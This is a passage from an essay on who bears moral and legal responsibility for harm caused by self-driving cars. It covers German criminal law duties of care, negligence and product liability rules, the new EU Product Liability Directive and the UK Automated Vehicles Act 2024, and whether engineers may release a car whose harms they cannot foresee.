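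Both conditions are matters of degree, and no car will respond to every morally relevant fact on the street. The conditions also don't specify how much failure is acceptable, so engineers still need a safety case. But they do give engineers a reason to ask, before release, who will understand the car well enough to answer for it.

### Releasing a car known to be unpredictable

Engineers may be doing something wrong just by releasing a car that they know could behave unexpectedly. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) examines this possibility in criminal law, mainly in Germany. One could argue that the people behind the car are never to blame for unexpected behavior, because the car acted on its own, or that they are always to blame, because they knew it could happen.

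Gless and colleagues argue that a self-driving car's unpredictability gives its makers duties of care and cannot release them from those duties. A zoo manager who lets a tiger out onto the street cannot excuse himself by saying that tigers are wild, because their wildness is why he had a duty to keep it caged.

The example is a good reply to an engineer who says only that nobody could have known, but it doesn't show that releasing a robotaxi is like releasing a tiger. A loose tiger does the neighbourhood no good, and the manager has taken no precautions. A guide dog is a closer comparison. It could one day bite a stranger, but trainers select it, test it and keep it in a harness, and its owner benefits greatly. Putting it on the street is wrong only if the trainers neglect those precautions or the remaining danger is too great.

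Gless and colleagues also discuss whether a car's own decision could break the link between its maker and the harm. If a careless driver puts a man in hospital and an arsonist then burns the hospital down, German courts would normally not attribute the man's death to the driver. A car that suddenly swerves onto the pavement might seem to break the link in the same way. Gless and colleagues reply that the swerve may really be due to bad programming, and that letting the maker off would leave the victim with nobody to hold responsible. The second point shows that the result would be unwelcome, but not that it would be mistaken. A better reason to hold the maker responsible is that the arsonist chose to burn the hospital, whereas a robotaxi has no purposes of its own.

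German law already imposes strict duties on manufacturers of dangerous products. A company must meet current scientific and technical standards and test the product adequately before selling it. It must then watch for reports of harm and respond at once by warning customers, recalling the product or withdrawing it. If it fails in these duties, its staff may be guilty of negligent or even intentional injury or homicide. Gless and colleagues would apply these duties to self-driving cars. When a new car malfunctions several times for no known reason and reprogramming doesn't help, its producer must take it off the market.

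Gless and colleagues don't want to punish a careful company whose car still causes a death. The company would know in general terms that some deaths were likely, so a strict rule about foreseeable harm would make selling the cars a crime even for a careful company. Traffic killed 3,377 people in Germany in 2014, mostly through human error, and a ban on safer cars would keep that number high. Gless and colleagues suggest treating the remaining harm as a risk that society has accepted. They would allow less of it for a robot toy, which does less good.

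It is easy to say that "society" accepts a risk when other people bear it. A pedestrian killed by a robotaxi may have voted against the cars or been too young to vote. Her family could reasonably accept that nobody goes to prison if the company took every sensible precaution, but they would still have a strong claim to compensation. Releasing an unpredictable car is therefore not always wrong, but it is wrong when engineers have skipped available precautions, when the remaining risk is too high for the good the cars do, or when the people who profit don't compensate the victims.

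Gless and colleagues wrote when German rules still required someone on board who could take over. Since 2021, German law has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas with nobody at the wheel, as long as a remote human supervisor can deactivate them. The basic duties of care that Gless and colleagues describe don't depend on a driver being present.

### What the law requires

Legal rules differ in how much they depend on foresight.

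| Legal rule | Main test | Role of foresight | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence in Britain and the United States | Whether the company took reasonable care | Central: the harm must be of a foreseeable kind | Long established |
| American product liability | Whether the design, manufacture or warnings were defective | Important for designs and warnings | In force, with differences between states |
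| New EU product liability directive | Whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect | Limited: claimants need not prove that the company could have foreseen the harm | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Whether the vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Indirect: the test concerns how safely the vehicles drive | Passed in May 2024; in 2025 the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 |

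In negligence, courts generally require only that the *kind* of harm was foreseeable. The leading British case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers left an open manhole in Edinburgh with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that badly burned him. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so the House of Lords allowed his claim. By similar reasoning, a company whose car hit a pedestrian could not escape liability just because no one could have predicted the sequence of software errors that caused the crash.

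Product liability shifts the focus from the company's conduct to the product, though only partly in the United States, where a claimant who challenges a design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Gless and colleagues add that American manufacturers must warn people about substantial hidden dangers. When they wrote, more than thirty states had also imposed some duties after sale, but courts had repeatedly refused to make manufacturers update products already sold. A jury applied American product law when it held Tesla partly responsible for the Key Largo crash.

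Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that under the European Union's new directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. In deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider, among other things, its ability to keep learning after release. A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous car by pointing out that the car learned to drive that way.

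Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software however it is supplied, and that companies cannot escape liability for a defect caused by an update or by the lack of a necessary safety update. This is almost the opposite of the American reluctance to require updates. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the law treats a product as under its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. Robotaxi companies update their cars constantly, so they would find it hard to argue that a fault arose after the cars left their control.

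A pedestrian with no access to the data could find it nearly impossible to prove a defect in a neural network. The directive eases this problem by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* reports that courts will presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

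Foresight still matters in one defence, which lets a manufacturer escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Matheson says that countries may restrict this defence under tight conditions. It is the closest that European product law comes to the incompatibility claim. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company knew. Gerstenecker and colleagues found by simulation that some driving models could handle roadworks with cones but not without them. A company whose car had that fault could hardly claim that it was undiscoverable.

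The directive's practical effect will be uneven at first. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted an implementing law, although ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland had not published even a draft by early December, according to Matheson. An injured person generally can't use a directive against a private company until national law implements it, so residents of a late country may be left under weaker rules. Cars already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, so even within one country, people hit by similar cars might have different rights. Jones Day warns, however, that a substantial modification or update could bring an older car under the new directive.

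The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). National law therefore still governs negligence claims. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software as a product, but the law has not yet changed. Legal 500 reports that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and that the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

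The Automated Vehicles Act requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. The Act also makes companies responsible for how an authorised car drives, and largely protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for driving offences while the car drives itself. This should make that person less likely to become a liability sink.

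Applying the standard will take judgement, because a fleet could injure far fewer people than careful drivers do and still occasionally do something no careful driver would, such as drive off with a person underneath. The Act's comparison with human drivers could mean that the fleet must be as safe overall, or that it must match them in every kind of situation. Regulators should probably require something of both, because a good average doesn't excuse leaving an easily prevented danger in place.

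The Act also deals with honesty more thoroughly than Rule 5. It creates offences for companies that withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, and for marketing that could confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. Although the word is disputed, the Act defines a vehicle as travelling "autonomously" when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. This is the loose sense of autonomy, and none of the Act's duties depend on whether the car has a will.

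### If the incompatibility claim were true

If engineers could neither foresee nor limit the harms of a strictly autonomous car, they might have a duty not to build one.

Such a car could also make it harder to decide who is responsible for it. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* proposes a test for when people keep full responsibility for a machine. The test traces who or what supplied the machine's rules, then who or what supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. If every chain ends with people outside the machine, the machine is not a moral agent and those people are fully responsible. A mousetrap fails this test for moral agency. Today's learned driving software also fails, because people wrote the program that adjusts it. A machine could pass only if the chains formed a loop, with the machine rewriting the rules by which it changed itself.

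The paper also rejects the idea that responsibility fades if a machine builds a machine that builds another. If it did, a person could avoid blame for a mousetrap by having a long enough row of simple machines assemble it.

A strictly autonomous car might contain such a loop and be a moral agent, but its makers would still bear some responsibility. Porter discusses a lawyer who follows a landlord's instructions to evict a poor tenant, knowing that the tenant will be homeless. She shares the responsibility because she could have resigned, but the landlord remains responsible too. In the same way, a car that knowingly did wrong could share the blame with the company that sent it out.

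There is a strong case that engineers should not release a car whose harms they cannot limit. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons because nobody could fairly answer for the deaths those weapons caused. That argument depends on this responsibility gap, but others do not. Engineers who knew that they could not limit a car's harms could not honestly write a safety case for it or show that it was as safe as a careful driver. Their existing duties would therefore require them not to release it.

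Letting the car choose its own goals would also add a risk for everybody on the street without improving the trip. A passenger wants to reach the hospital, and a car without any goals of its own can take her there. By Porter's test, no good purpose would justify the risk. Harris's worry about owning a self-governing being is a separate objection on behalf of the car.

The best argument on the other side is that parents create strictly autonomous beings all the time. They can't know what their children will do in forty years, and some children grow up to kill people, but having a child is not normally wrong. But children start out weak and slow, and they gain power over many years while adults teach them and watch how they turn out. A company, by contrast, could build ten thousand copies of an unfamiliar mind and give each a two-tonne vehicle on its first day.

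Another objection is that if nobody can foresee what the car will do, nobody can know that it will do more harm than human drivers. Wheeler speculated that it might be kinder and more careful than any of them. But the people it could harm have not agreed to take that risk. When engineers can offer an ordinary driverless car with a measured safety record, they need a better reason to choose the unpredictable one than the possibility that it will be safe.

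Engineers might also want to build a strictly autonomous car only to study it, on a closed track with a speed limiter and a high wall. A duty not to release the car would allow this experiment, which could be valuable. But if the wall worked, engineers could limit the car's harm, which contradicts half of the incompatibility claim. If the claim were true as stated, the experiment would be as dangerous as driving the car on the street, and the duty would forbid building the car as well as releasing it.

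A duty that applied only to strictly autonomous machines would be hard to follow, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine governs itself. Engineers would do better to follow a more general rule that nobody should release a car without good evidence that its harms are foreseeable enough and limited enough to justify the risk. A strictly autonomous car could one day meet that condition only if the incompatibility claim is false. If one did, its makers would also have to consider what they owed the car.
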